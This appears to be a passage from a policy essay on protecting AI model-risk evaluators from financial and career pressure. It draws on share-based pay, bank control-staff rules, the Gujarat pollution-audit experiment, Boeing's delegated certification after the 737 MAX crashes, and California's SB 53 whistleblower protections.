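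On the other hand, a 5% fall in the share price is probably too high an estimate for a short delay. Anthropic was worth $1.27 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, so a 5% fall would be about $64 billion. Dina puts the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion. Delaying a model by a few weeks could not lose nearly $64 billion in sales, although investors might take the delay as a sign of deeper trouble. If a delay cut the price by 1%, an evaluator with $10 million in shares would be back to an expected loss of $20,000.

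Shares could also make an evaluator more careful, because a disaster after the release would hurt the price as well. Suppose that releasing the model on time might lead to an incident that cuts the share price by 40%, and that a delay would prevent it. A shareholder who thought only about money would prefer the delay if

0.40 × (chance of the incident) > 0.05,

which means a chance above 12.5%. Even if the incident would make the shares worthless, the shareholder would accept any risk below 5% to avoid the cost of a delay. Companies set danger thresholds partly to prevent catastrophes much less likely than that, and most of the victims would own no shares. So for the risks that matter most here, shares probably push towards release.

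These sums are useful for comparing incentives, but not for predicting how much an evaluator's judgment will shift, because no study shows how much bias an expected loss of $20,000 produces.

### Paying evaluators in cash

In 2024 Adam Scholl proposed paying risk evaluators in cash rather than shares. He argued that nearly everyone at AI companies, including those who decide whether a new model is safe to release, received much of their pay in shares that would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models. Anyone whose job was to warn of danger would therefore risk a lot of money by doing so.

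Some readers replied that the companies did not have the cash. One estimated that the big AI companies paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in shares, so paying a thousand of them entirely in cash would cost an extra $600 million a year. But few employees work on evaluations. At the same rate, paying 50 evaluators entirely in cash would cost about an extra $30 million a year, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed. The largest companies can now afford this, though a small start-up might not be able to.

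A more serious objection is that paying evaluators in cash instead of shares would make them harder to recruit. A company can match the value of shares when it grants them, but it can't easily match later gains. Someone who took cash from Anthropic in February 2026 would have missed a rise of several times the shares' value. The company could pay a premium or invest the money in a broad index fund, so that evaluators' savings could grow without depending on their employer's share price. Neither would make up for missing a rise like Anthropic's. Some good evaluators would build models instead, though nobody knows how many.

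Another participant suggested that shares make evaluators more credible. If people with millions at stake say that the company should stop, their colleagues can see that the warning costs them money. Owning shares may also make evaluators seem less like outsiders. The same participant still thought cash was better, given how AI companies work. Someone else replied that a company should act on a risk estimate according to rules fixed in advance, however loyal the evaluator seems. That is how it should work, but release decisions still involve a lot of judgment, so an evaluator's standing among colleagues matters.

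Companies can give employees a sense of belonging without tying them to the share price. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of shares for employees other than its founders. These shares carry votes on certain limited matters but no economic rights, so an evaluator could hold them without gaining from a launch. Anthropic also says in the filing that it intends the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust to be "financially disinterested", which is the principle Scholl wanted to apply to evaluators.

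The company would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator. Job titles are a poor guide, because a product engineer may spend two weeks helping with elicitation and a communications employee may rewrite the report's summary. A safer definition would include anyone who can choose tests, grade or discard runs, classify incidents or edit the report, along with the managers who set those people's pay. A definition this wide makes it harder to borrow staff from other teams, and someone who moves from training models to testing them will already own company shares.

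Financial conflicts of interest are hardest to remove for executives. Each of Anthropic's founders holds more than $20 billion in shares, according to Cameron. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but the size of the gift still depends on the share price. If the company pays its evaluators in cash, executives may get less biased results, but they will have the same personal interest in how the company responds to them.

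As he was starting a job at Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith agreed in a reply to Scholl that his conflict of interest was real. He wrote that it could bias a safety evaluation, and that it could also lead someone who judged the evidence correctly to choose what was good for shareholders over what was good for the world. Refusing the shares would help a good deal, though an employee might still keep quiet to protect their salary.

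Carlsmith still planned to accept the shares. He wanted to be able to donate, and gave weight to personal reasons such as security, freedom to choose later work and helping his family. He said he would keep thinking about it, and might sell or give up the shares if his role or his view of the drawbacks changed. He was also unsure which general rule to support. If safety staff gave up their shares without cash in return, their jobs would become less attractive than jobs building models, especially to strong researchers who care about both safety and money.

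Carlsmith's account is unusually candid, and his reasons for taking the money are ordinary ones that many evaluators would share. His plan to reconsider later is weaker, because he will be the one judging whether his own conflict of interest has become too serious. He starts from a better position than the students whom Babcock and colleagues warned about self-serving bias, because, unlike them, he does not think he is immune to it. A company would still do better to set a rule for everyone than to leave the decision to each employee.

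### Late shares, bonuses and the recovery of pay

If a company insists on paying in shares, it can require staff to hold them for several years. An evaluator who can't sell for five years has little reason to worry about a one-month delay to a model's release, since the share price will probably have recovered by then. Hidden faults in the model will also have had time to appear. But the evaluator stays invested in the company for longer, and would still lose from any delay that lets a rival take the company's customers permanently. Deferred shares suit an executive whose decisions shape the company's value over many years, but cash is better for an evaluator, who needs to be neutral about one particular result.

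Measurement staff can still receive bonuses if the bonuses don't depend on launches. A company could pay them for completing the planned tests, documenting discarded runs or finding faults in old evaluations. But a bonus from a company-wide pool still depends on launches if the pool grows with revenue. A bonus for the number of tests completed would reward speed and so bring back the problem in Holmström and Milgrom's model. Boeing has included safety measures in its executives' bonuses, but an evaluator paid for good safety figures would have a reason to produce good figures. Removing bonuses alone may not change much, because Wells Fargo's dismissed employees blamed pressure from managers far more often than bonuses.

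Recovering pay after a failure works best as a deterrent to clear dishonesty, such as reporting 31 when the log shows 34. If the company also took back pay whenever a model an evaluator had cleared caused harm, it would punish honest evaluators who had been unlucky, and some would protect themselves by calling every model dangerous. Pay recovery could also corrupt incident classification. If an evaluator would lose $200,000 when a model they cleared has a "severe" incident, the colleague who classifies the incident might understate its severity to protect a friend's savings.

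The contract should therefore let the company recover pay only when an employee has falsified or hidden results, and a board committee should decide each case after hearing the employee. After OpenAI's exit agreements, staff at any AI company may reasonably suspect that a recovery clause is meant for critics. The company can reduce that suspicion by stating in the clause that it can never recover pay because an employee reported a concern or criticised the company.

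### Pay rules for control staff at banks

Banking regulators have dealt with a similar problem since the 2008 financial crisis. In 2009 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, central banks and finance ministries, backed principles on pay. Under these principles, staff in financial and risk control should be independent and have enough authority, and their pay should reflect the importance of their role but not depend on the business areas they oversee. Under the board's standards from the same year, the performance targets for these staff should come mainly from the goals of their own function.

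The board thought control staff should be paid differently from senior executives and others whose decisions expose a bank to risk. For the executives and other risk-takers, it suggested deferring 40% to 60% of variable pay for at least three years and awarding more than half of variable pay in shares or similar instruments.

In similar guidance from 2010, US banking agencies told banks not to base the incentive pay of control staff substantially on the financial results of the units those staff review, and to pay enough to attract qualified people.

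Neither document has the force of law by itself. The Financial Stability Board depends on national authorities to apply its principles, and US guidance does not bind banks as a regulation does. In 2010 Congress ordered agencies to write binding rules on incentive pay. They proposed versions in 2011, 2016 and 2024 but had not issued a final rule by the end of 2024. US agencies withdrew several other pieces of guidance in 2025, so the status of the 2010 guidance needs checking before anyone cites it as current. None of these rules applies to AI companies.

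An AI company that copied the banking rules word for word might miss their purpose. A large bank has many business units, so a risk officer who reviews the mortgage department can own bank shares whose value doesn't depend much on mortgages. At a company that sells access to a few models, the share price depends heavily on the product the evaluator is testing. Paying that evaluator in company shares is therefore more like paying the risk officer according to mortgage sales than like paying them in bank shares.

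There is also some evidence that a risk manager's relative pay matters. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at US bank holding companies. Its measures included whether the chief risk officer was one of the five highest-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it.

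The study does not prove that raising a risk officer's pay makes a bank safer, because cautious banks may both pay their risk officers well and avoid dangerous loans. Its index also combines pay with other features, such as the experience of the board's risk committee. The pay could include shares, so the study can't show whether cash is better. It does give a company a reason to keep total pay the same when it takes shares away. If evaluators end up earning half as much as the engineers whose models they test, their colleagues may conclude that the evaluators' work matters less.

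### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best experimental evidence on paying people to check someone else's product. In Gujarat, India, certain industrial plants had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could lose a customer.

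The researchers worked with the regulator for two years and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The first group kept the old system. In the second group, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors in the second group could also earn a bonus for accuracy, which the researchers judged against the engineers' readings.

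Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles of dust and soot), when 59% actually did. Their readings tended to fall just below the limit, even where the true level was far above it. Auditors in the reformed group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited then cut emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the worst polluters, presumably because they no longer expected a false report to protect them.

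Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the reformed one, in which someone else chose them, paid them and checked their work. The reform therefore changed how these firms behaved and did not just select more honest auditors.

Every plant in the reformed group got random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so Duflo and colleagues can credit the improvement only to the package as a whole. The bonus can't explain any improvement in the first year because it began in the second. Comparing the two years doesn't isolate the bonus's effect either, since it began for the whole group at once, after auditors had had a year to get used to the re-checks. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an accuracy bonus would work on its own.

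An AI company can copy much of the Gujarat package for its own employees. It can choose each model's evaluators by lottery from a qualified pool, so that a product leader can't ask for a lenient one. It can also pay their salaries from a central safety budget and have other people repeat a random share of their tests. Repeating tests may work better than it did in Gujarat, because a stored copy of a model stays the same while a factory's emissions change from day to day.

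The central payment is harder to reproduce. Gujarat's auditors got their fee from a pool that no plant controlled, but a company controls its own safety budget. An evaluator who owns shares in the company is even less independent, like an auditor who owns part of the plant being audited. Randomly assigning employees to evaluations also does not help when the whole company wants a launch. So the experiment supports removing a product team's control over its evaluators, but it does not show how far a company can reform itself when it employs every evaluator.

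Accuracy pay has two further problems in an AI company. If 95 of every 100 tested models are safe, an evaluator who always answers "safe" will be right 95% of the time. The bonus would have to give much more weight to missed dangers, or depend on test cases whose correct answers the company already knows. The bonus would also have to be very large to outweigh the other incentives. Suppose an evaluator expects to lose $95,000 by filing an adverse report. If colleagues re-check one report in five, and a re-check exposes a false result 70% of the time, a false report has a 14% chance of discovery. Discovery would have to cost the evaluator $95,000 / 0.14, or about $680,000, to offset the gain from filing a false report. Removing the stake is cheaper than outweighing it. If the company first reduced the stake to $10,000, a penalty of about $71,000 would be enough.

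### Changing the pay of people already on the staff

Experienced evaluators may already own shares worth far more than a year's pay, so they need a way to sell them even if new evaluators are paid in cash. US rules let employees schedule share sales in advance, and those who are not directors or officers normally have to wait at least 30 days before the first sale. An evaluator who schedules sales at a quiet time doesn't have to decide again whether to sell when a test goes badly. At Anthropic, lock-up agreements limit how soon these sales could start, unless the company and its banks agree to an exception.

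Until the shares are gone, an evaluator with a large holding could still design tests and teach others, while people with smaller stakes sign the verdicts. The company would need to set a limit on the holdings of those who sign. With the figures in the worked example, an adverse report would reduce the expected value of a $200,000 holding by $2,000, which seems small enough for a well-paid employee to ignore. The limit would not reduce the expected loss from a lower chance of promotion. A fixed dollar limit will be unfair to some people, but it is easier to enforce than a judgment about how much each person's holdings matter to them.

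If evaluators had to give up their unvested shares, those who had served longest would lose the most, and many would leave. The company could instead replace the shares with cash worth the same on the date of the change, paid on the original vesting dates. It should set that value by a formula, such as the average share price over the previous three months, so that evaluators don't have to negotiate it with a manager who is waiting for a test result.

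## Reviews, promotion and protection from interference: the Boeing case

Even an evaluator paid entirely in cash has a manager who can rate, promote, reassign or dismiss them. The aircraft manufacturer Boeing has struggled with this problem for years, because more than a thousand of its employees do safety work on behalf of the US government while Boeing manages their careers. After two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019, Boeing reorganized these employees, Congress passed a law to protect them, and the government fined Boeing for pressuring them.

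### How Boeing's employees act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must confirm that every airliner design meets its safety rules and that each finished aircraft matches the approved design. US law has let regulators delegate such work since the 1920s. Boeing has held its current authority, called an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), since 2009. The Boeing employees who do the delegated work are called unit members.

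The FAA delegates largely because it has too few people to do everything itself. A 2024 audit by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues*, counts more than 6,800 processes in the final assembly of the 737 and 787 alone. FAA inspectors completed only a few hundred audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years. A manufacturer's engineers also tend to know its aircraft better than a visiting inspector does, just as an AI company's staff know its models.

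In a typical design case, Boeing engineers prepare evidence that a part meets a rule, and a unit member decides on the FAA's behalf whether it is good enough. Other unit members inspect parts and finished aircraft. While doing this work, unit members are legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it. Many also have ordinary Boeing duties, so the same person may represent the government and work towards a Boeing deadline on the same day.

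Until 2021, Boeing ran the ODA within the same organization as its design engineers and business units. It then moved the ODA's administration into a separate safety office, whose head reports to the chief engineer. In 2022 it added an ombudsperson, a neutral adviser for unit members with concerns about their work. Boeing still proposes candidates for the unit, but under a 2020 law it can no longer give them final approval.

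### What investigators concluded about the 737 MAX

The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to a faulty sensor. In September 2020, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives described several cases in which Boeing employees with delegated authority had failed to pass important safety information to the FAA. Years before the crashes, one of these employees had asked colleagues about repeated activation of MCAS and about faulty sensor data. Boeing did not act adequately on the questions, and the FAA never learned of them.

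This employee noticed the danger and raised it. The failure came afterwards, when the concern stayed inside the company. An evaluator at an AI company could similarly mention an odd result to the product team, accept a quick reassurance and leave the result out of the report.

In a separate 2021 review, DOT OIG concluded that the structure of Boeing's ODA did not ensure that its staff were independent enough. But it found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The FAA had misunderstood MCAS partly because its own guidance was weak and because it did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments until after the first crash. The evidence therefore shows that unit members were badly placed to resist pressure, but not that pressure on them caused the crashes.

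Whistleblowers told the Senate Commerce Committee that 737 MAX production staff faced "relentless" schedule pressure and that Boeing had ignored warnings from specialist engineers. Protecting those engineers' careers would not have been enough, because someone also had to act on their warnings.

### Four surveys of pressure

Boeing surveyed its unit members in November 2016, while it was certifying the 737 MAX. Of those who answered, 39% perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey became public only because a whistleblower gave it to the House committee.

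In 2021 the FAA interviewed 32 unit members, and 35% of them, or about eleven people, raised concerns about their independence. Even if the FAA had chosen the 32 at random, the true share among all unit members could have been from about 20% to 50%. In a later independent survey, nearly 25% of respondents feared retaliation.

The surveys asked different questions of different people, so the fall from 39% to 35% to 25% doesn't show a slow improvement. The closest match for the latest figure is the 29% who worried about consequences in 2016, and a four-point difference between surveys with different wording means little. The people most afraid of retaliation may also have declined to answer, particularly when their employer was asking.

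For the fourth survey, in May 2024, Boeing asked a different group, about 2,100 manufacturing employees, whether they agreed that "Schedule pressures do not cause my team to lower our standards." Only 47% answered favourably, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024). The other 53% includes neutral answers, so it doesn't mean that half the teams had lowered their standards. But employees reported this much pressure when the factory was running well below its earlier pace. The FAA was limiting Boeing to 38 new 737 MAX aircraft a month, compared with up to 52 a month in 2018.

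An AI company that surveys its evaluators should ask separately whether they have felt pressure and whether they would dare to report it. In a team of 20, 25% is five people, and a manager could probably guess who they are from their comments. An outside organization should therefore collect the answers and give the company only the totals.

### What the reorganization left in place

Congress ordered an independent review of how Boeing managed safety. The experts held more than 250 interviews, read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, and published their conclusions in February 2024 as the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. They thought the reorganization had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but had not removed them, "particularly with regards to salary and furlough ranking". A furlough ranking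 determines whom the company sends home first when there is too little work.

Unit members told the panel about limited career growth, changes in their leaders' behaviour and new assignments they had not asked for. A manager can put pressure on an employee in any of these ways without mentioning an aircraft or a safety finding. Each can also have an innocent explanation, which makes it hard for the employee to complain and for an investigator to prove interference.

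The reorganization was also incomplete. Some engineers who were unit members had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, despite the change "on paper". Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure. An outsider who saw only the new organization chart would have thought these engineers were better protected than they were.

The panel found another weakness in the annual audits of engineers' delegated work. An engineer's company supervisor took part in the audit and also had authority over the engineer's pay and career. If an engineer rejected a design and delayed the supervisor's project, the supervisor could describe the rejection in the audit as poor technical judgment. A career penalty for the rejection would then look like the result of a quality check.

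The same conflict of interest affected complaints, because managers who controlled promotions and discipline could also be asked to investigate safety reports, including those from their own part of the company. Employees doubted that Boeing's confidential reporting system was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers, but Boeing did not consistently record the concerns they raised this way. A company that counts only formal reports would miss many such concerns.

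The panel asked Boeing for measurements of how well the new protections worked, but Boeing supplied none, and the panel did not measure this itself. It relied mainly on interviews and gave examples of career penalties without estimating how common they were. Some employees said that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before the interviews, which may have made them more guarded. Still, the panel had far better access than outsiders usually get, and its main criticisms concern rules and procedures that it could check for itself. In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, as it announced in *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

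Protection from interference also made some unit members and product engineers hesitant to discuss compliance with each other, because a heated technical argument might look like interference. The panel recommended telling both groups explicitly that unit members may mentor engineers and help them prepare their evidence. An AI company could easily discourage such conversations too. Evaluators need to ask the people who built a model how it works, and a rule that made those conversations risky would lead to worse tests.

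### The weight of safety in executives' bonuses

The executives at the top of the reporting line had little direct financial reason to protect unit members. In 2022 an operational score had a 15% weight in their annual bonuses, and product safety made up a third of that score, or 5% of the target bonus. Executives received 116% of their target, so product safety accounted for about 4% of the bonus they were paid.

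The long-term bonus plan also required executives to complete training in safety management. Attendance is easy to verify, but it does not measure how an executive treats someone who stops a delivery.

Raising the 4% to 40% would not necessarily have helped unit members, since executives might then have gained from fewer findings. Measuring how executives' subordinates treated the people who reported faults would help more, although that is much harder to put into a formula.

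### Complaints that outlasted the performance review

Boeing must tell the FAA when a unit member alleges undue pressure. DOT OIG examined 34 such allegations. The FAA had closed 14 of them, after an average of 335 days. The other 20 had been under review for an average of more than 454 days, two of them for over two years.

Before June 2023, Boeing had also taken almost six months on average to notify the FAA. It then began notifying the FAA within seven days, but still left out details the FAA needed to judge Boeing's own investigation. Meanwhile, the FAA added another layer of review to make its decisions more consistent, which extended its internal time limit from 30 days to 75.

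In a company with annual performance reviews, a complaint that takes 335 days to decide will usually still be open at the next review. The manager accused of interference may then rate the person who complained. An AI company should have someone else do that review as soon as a complaint arrives, and set a deadline, perhaps 30 days, for deciding the complaint.

FAA managers told the auditors that unit members were most likely to face pressure at the final inspection, since Boeing can deliver an aircraft as soon as it has the certificate. When unit members did these inspections, Boeing could present an aircraft at any time. After the FAA took over the inspections, it made Boeing schedule them, which reduced the pressure on FAA inspectors. Evaluators are in a similar position when they do a safety evaluation just before a launch, and product teams could likewise schedule these evaluations in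 advance.

The regulator also made mistakes of judgment. In August 2023 FAA managers asked to return the final inspections to Boeing, without knowing about the open complaints of undue pressure. The official who drafted the request believed quality was steadily improving. The auditors analysed that official's own figures for the 737 and found that problems per inspection rose by 0.091 a month, or almost three over the whole period. Inspectors may have become better at finding problems, but the data did not show an improvement in quality.

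### Whether a slow career penalty is illegal

Since December 2020, US law has forbidden supervisors at manufacturers of large aircraft to interfere with unit members' delegated work. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* defines two kinds of interference. The first is "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as harassment, berating or threats, that a reasonable person would conclude was meant to improperly influence a unit member's work. The second is giving a unit member duties that conflict with the delegated work.

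Suppose a unit member refuses to approve an aircraft in January. In March, the manager ranks this person eleventh in a team of twelve, down from sixth a year earlier. The manager writes that they need to "collaborate better" and doesn't mention the aircraft.

The ranking is behaviour, but it is hard to call it blatant. A witness could recognize harassment, beratement or threats at once, whereas a low ranking looks the same whether the motive is revenge or an honest opinion. The complainant would also have to show that a reasonable person would infer an intention to influence the work. The other part of the definition doesn't apply, because a ranking is not a duty. It might apply if the manager gave the unit member so much ordinary work that no time was left for inspections.

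The slow career penalty probably falls outside this definition unless the manager announces it. The law covers a threat such as "I'll remember this in March", but a manager who remembers it in March without having said so runs much less risk. The FAA or a court could take a broader view, particularly of a pattern that affected several unit members.

Other rules fill part of the gap. As a condition of its ODA, Boeing must ensure that no conflicting duties "or other interference" affect unit members' work. This duty is wider than the prohibition on individual supervisors. A separate aviation whistleblower law forbids companies to discriminate in pay or conditions against employees who report safety violations. But an employee normally has only 90 days to complain to the Department of Labor, and someone who never gets promoted may be unable to say on which day the penalty occurred.

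The 2020 law also depends heavily on the employer. A unit member must report interference to an office inside Boeing, which investigates and sends its results to the FAA. An AI company that copied this would need to let complainants go to someone else from the start, such as a board member or an outside lawyer.

### Fines, and the return of Boeing's authority

The FAA's penalties since 2020 have been small for a company of Boeing's size.

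| Date | Reason | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Boeing missed targets in a 2015 agreement to improve its compliance | $5.4 million |
| February 2021 | Two cases that included undue pressure on unit members | $1.22 million |
| September 2025, paid January 2026 | Quality violations, two unairworthy aircraft, and pressure on a unit member | $3.14 million |

The two cases that Boeing settled in 2021 began when the FAA proposed penalties in August 2020. One concerned the improper structure of the ODA and interference with its members, and the other concerned an aircraft inspection (FAA, 2021). The FAA also alleged that Boeing had retaliated against an ODA manager for filing a report of undue pressure. According to FAA's *2021 Signed Interference Settlement Agreement* (2022), the FAA dropped that allegation after looking further into the evidence and reduced the total by $33,333. The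 retaliation charge was the only one dropped and had made up less than 3% of the proposed penalties.

The 2025 case was easier to prove. The FAA (2025) found that a Boeing employee outside the ODA pressed a unit member to sign off on a 737 MAX so that Boeing could keep to its delivery schedule, even though the unit member had decided that the aircraft did not meet the applicable standards. The unit member had judged the aircraft correctly, so independence had not failed completely. But the violations occurred between September 2023 and February 2024, well after Boeing's reorganization. The FAA did not say whether the employee who applied the pressure was a supervisor. If not, the 2020 prohibition on individuals would not have applied.

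Boeing paid the full amount in January 2026, but the public learned of this only in September, from Reuters' *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026). The FAA had imposed the maximum fine the law allowed, which was still far less than the price of a single 737 MAX. Senator Richard Blumenthal had called such fines "easily absorbed as the cost of doing business".

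Losing its delegated authority was probably a stronger incentive for Boeing. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. It also renewed the ODA in 2022 for three years instead of the usual five, and its review covered interference and independence, among other matters, according to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee. Another three-year renewal took effect in June 2025. AirlineGeeks' *FAA Renews Program Allowing Boeing to Carry Out Agency Tasks* (2025) quotes the FAA as saying it had seen improvements in most of the areas it monitored. One of its criteria was that Boeing had introduced policies against interference, which is much easier to show than that interference had stopped.

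On September 29, 2025, the FAA began letting Boeing certify some aircraft again, and the two alternated weeks. After eight months, quality findings were similar in Boeing's weeks and the FAA's. On July 20, 2026, Boeing regained the authority to certify all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (FAA, 2026).

The alternating weeks were a sensible test, because if unit members had been overlooking faults under pressure, Boeing's weeks should have produced fewer findings. But Boeing knew whose week it was and could in principle have saved the aircraft with the fewest faults for the FAA's weeks, which would have lowered the FAA's count and hidden any leniency by unit members. Everyone also knew that the outcome would decide whether Boeing got its authority back, so managers had an unusually strong reason not to pressure unit members. The comparison did not include unit members who approve designs.

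An AI company's evaluators have less protection than Boeing's unit members, because no agency can take the work away from their employer if a manager pressures them. An internal policy against retaliation would probably not achieve more at an AI company than the law, the fines and the reorganization achieved at Boeing.

### Promotion and future employers in finance

Studies from finance show more directly how convenient judgments can help a person's career. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik, 2003) followed about 12,000 stock analysts from 1983 to 2000 and compared their forecasts of company earnings with their later moves between more and less prestigious brokerage firms.

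Accurate analysts were more likely to move up. Among equally accurate analysts, those whose forecasts were more optimistic than their colleagues' also did better. Accuracy mattered less and optimism mattered more when the analyst's firm was helping to sell shares of the company being analyzed, and during the stock market boom of the late 1990s.

An AI company resembles the firm selling the shares, because it profits from the product its own staff assess. The study can't prove that analysts raised their forecasts to get promoted, because cheerful people may both make optimistic forecasts and be good at getting hired. Even so, an industry that keeps promoting optimists will end up with optimists in its senior jobs, whether or not anyone changed a forecast.

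A future employer can also influence a judgment. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia, 2016) studied credit analysts who left a rating agency to join a company they had rated. Before they moved, these analysts rated their future employers more favorably than other agencies did. They did not do this for the other companies they covered, so they were probably not just generous raters.

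Elisabeth Kempf found a more encouraging pattern in *The Job Rating Game* (2020). Among analysts at the rating agency Moody's who assessed complex securities, the more accurate ones were more likely to get jobs at investment banks. The hope of a better job can therefore encourage careful work if the new employer wants accuracy. The danger of biased judgment is greatest when analysts assess the organization they hope to join.

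Many companies make this situation routine by using their internal audit department as a training ground for managers. An auditor spends a few years checking other departments and then joins one of them. William Messier and colleagues reported in 2011 that external auditors charged such companies higher fees and regarded their internal auditors as less objective, though no less competent. Margaret Christ and colleagues (2015) found that companies which rotated staff through internal audit had lower-quality financial reports, though safeguards such as a strong audit committee reduced the difference. These findings are only suggestive, because companies that rotate their auditors may differ from others in many ways, but they fit the pattern among credit analysts.

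### Who should write the reviews

The most direct protection for AI evaluators is to bar anyone who is waiting for a result from influencing the formal rating, pay, bonus or layoff ranking of the person who produces it. Boeing's experience suggests checking each of these separately, because a company can move an evaluator to a new manager and still rank them for layoffs against the old manager's engineers.

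Product leaders know useful things about evaluators, such as whether they explain their methods clearly or miss agreed dates for no good reason. A company could collect these comments after both sides agree on the evaluation plan and before anyone sees a score. The product leader could then describe how the evaluator works without knowing whether the result will be welcome. Later complaints should cite a specific event that somebody else can check, such as "sent the results four days late without warning", rather than a general judgment such as "not a team player".

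Evaluators' managers can be biased too. The head of a safety team may have promised executives that testing will finish on time, or may want alarming results to justify a larger budget. A second reviewer from outside the team should therefore read a sample of the test work and rate its quality without knowing whether the company liked the result.

### A separate promotion ladder

If the only way to a senior salary is through a product team, ambitious evaluators will think about how product leaders see them. A separate ladder would let them reach the same grades and pay as senior engineers without leaving evaluation. Promotion could depend on, for example, designing tests that other teams adopt or correctly judging cases whose answers the company already knows. A panel with no one from the affected product line would decide who gets promoted.

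A career path for evaluators needs enough substantive senior jobs, because good evaluators will not stay long in work that bores them, even if their independence is protected. If a company has 40 evaluators and one senior post, most of them will look elsewhere. Small companies may be unable to offer enough senior posts, and evaluators who never leave the team may lose touch with how developers build new models. The FAA's panel heard at Boeing that experienced unit members were leaving faster than the company replaced them, even though it offered incentive pay to keep them.

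### A guaranteed job to return to

A company can bring fresh knowledge into safety testing by borrowing engineers from other teams for a year or two. These engineers will want to know what job they will have afterwards, particularly if their first important finding delays a former manager's launch. The company should guarantee them in writing a job at the same grade or higher, chosen by someone other than the leaders whose models they tested.

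The guarantee could backfire if it returns an engineer to the team they came from, because they would then be judging their future colleagues, as the credit analysts did. The engineer should return to a different product where possible, and should not test models from any team they left or applied to join within the past year. The credit analysts inflated ratings only for their future employers, so a restriction on particular teams is probably enough, and a ban on all moves into product work would do the company more harm than good.

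When an analyst leaves a US rating agency for a company they helped to rate, the agency must review their work on that company from the previous year. An AI company could take a similar precaution when an evaluator joins a product team, by having someone else re-examine the evaluator's recent verdicts on that team's models. Evaluators would then know in advance that such a move leads to a review.

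### Following evaluators after an adverse finding

Comparing promotions is the obvious way to detect career penalties, but the result is very uncertain when the groups are small. Suppose that over three years 20 evaluators file adverse findings and 20 do not. Five of those who filed findings are promoted, compared with nine of those who did not. The gap is 20 percentage points, but the true difference could plausibly be anything from a 9-point advantage for those who filed findings to a 49-point disadvantage.

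Detecting a smaller penalty would be even harder. If the real promotion rates were 25% and 35%, a company would need about 330 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding the difference. No AI company is likely to have that many evaluators in comparable jobs. A statement that "we found no significant difference in promotions" would therefore offer almost no reassurance.

Examining individual cases would work better. When an evaluator files an adverse finding, someone outside the reporting line should record the evaluator's latest rating, pay, layoff ranking and assignments, then check them again after six, twelve and twenty-four months. If any of these has got worse, the manager should have to explain why, preferably with evidence from before the finding. That person should also interview evaluators who leave, because otherwise the records would miss the people treated worst.

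Everyone must remain open to criticism under this procedure. An evaluator who expects a poor review could file a doubtful finding to gain protection, so evidence from before the finding matters. The company should also track what happens to evaluators who clear a model that the safety team expected to fail. They may face pressure from the opposite direction, and protecting only people who report bad news would bias evaluators toward reporting it.

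A board committee is the best body to review these cases, because personnel departments usually report to the executives who want the launch. It should see every case in which an evaluator's position worsened, along with the manager's explanation. With a few dozen evaluators, this might take a few hours a year.

### Whistleblower protection under SB 53

California's SB 53 gives some AI employees protection that goes further than the aviation rule on interference. It covers employees of frontier AI developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Most evaluators and incident reviewers at these companies should qualify, but an engineer who happens to find a problem while working on something else may not. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer if they report a suspected violation of the law.

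An employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. In broad terms, the law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

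| | Aviation rule on interference | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Unit members at makers of large aircraft | Employees responsible for the risk of critical AI incidents |
| What it forbids | Blatant or egregious pressure, and conflicting duties | Retaliation for a protected report |
| A quiet career penalty | Probably not covered | Covered if a protected report contributed to it |
| Main gap | The employee must show obvious misconduct | Many ordinary test results are not protected reports |

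SB 53 is much better suited to slow penalties. The employee has to show that the report was probably a contributing factor in their treatment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. The manager of the employee who fell from sixth to eleventh would have to justify the ranking, and the employee would not need to prove that anyone had behaved outrageously.

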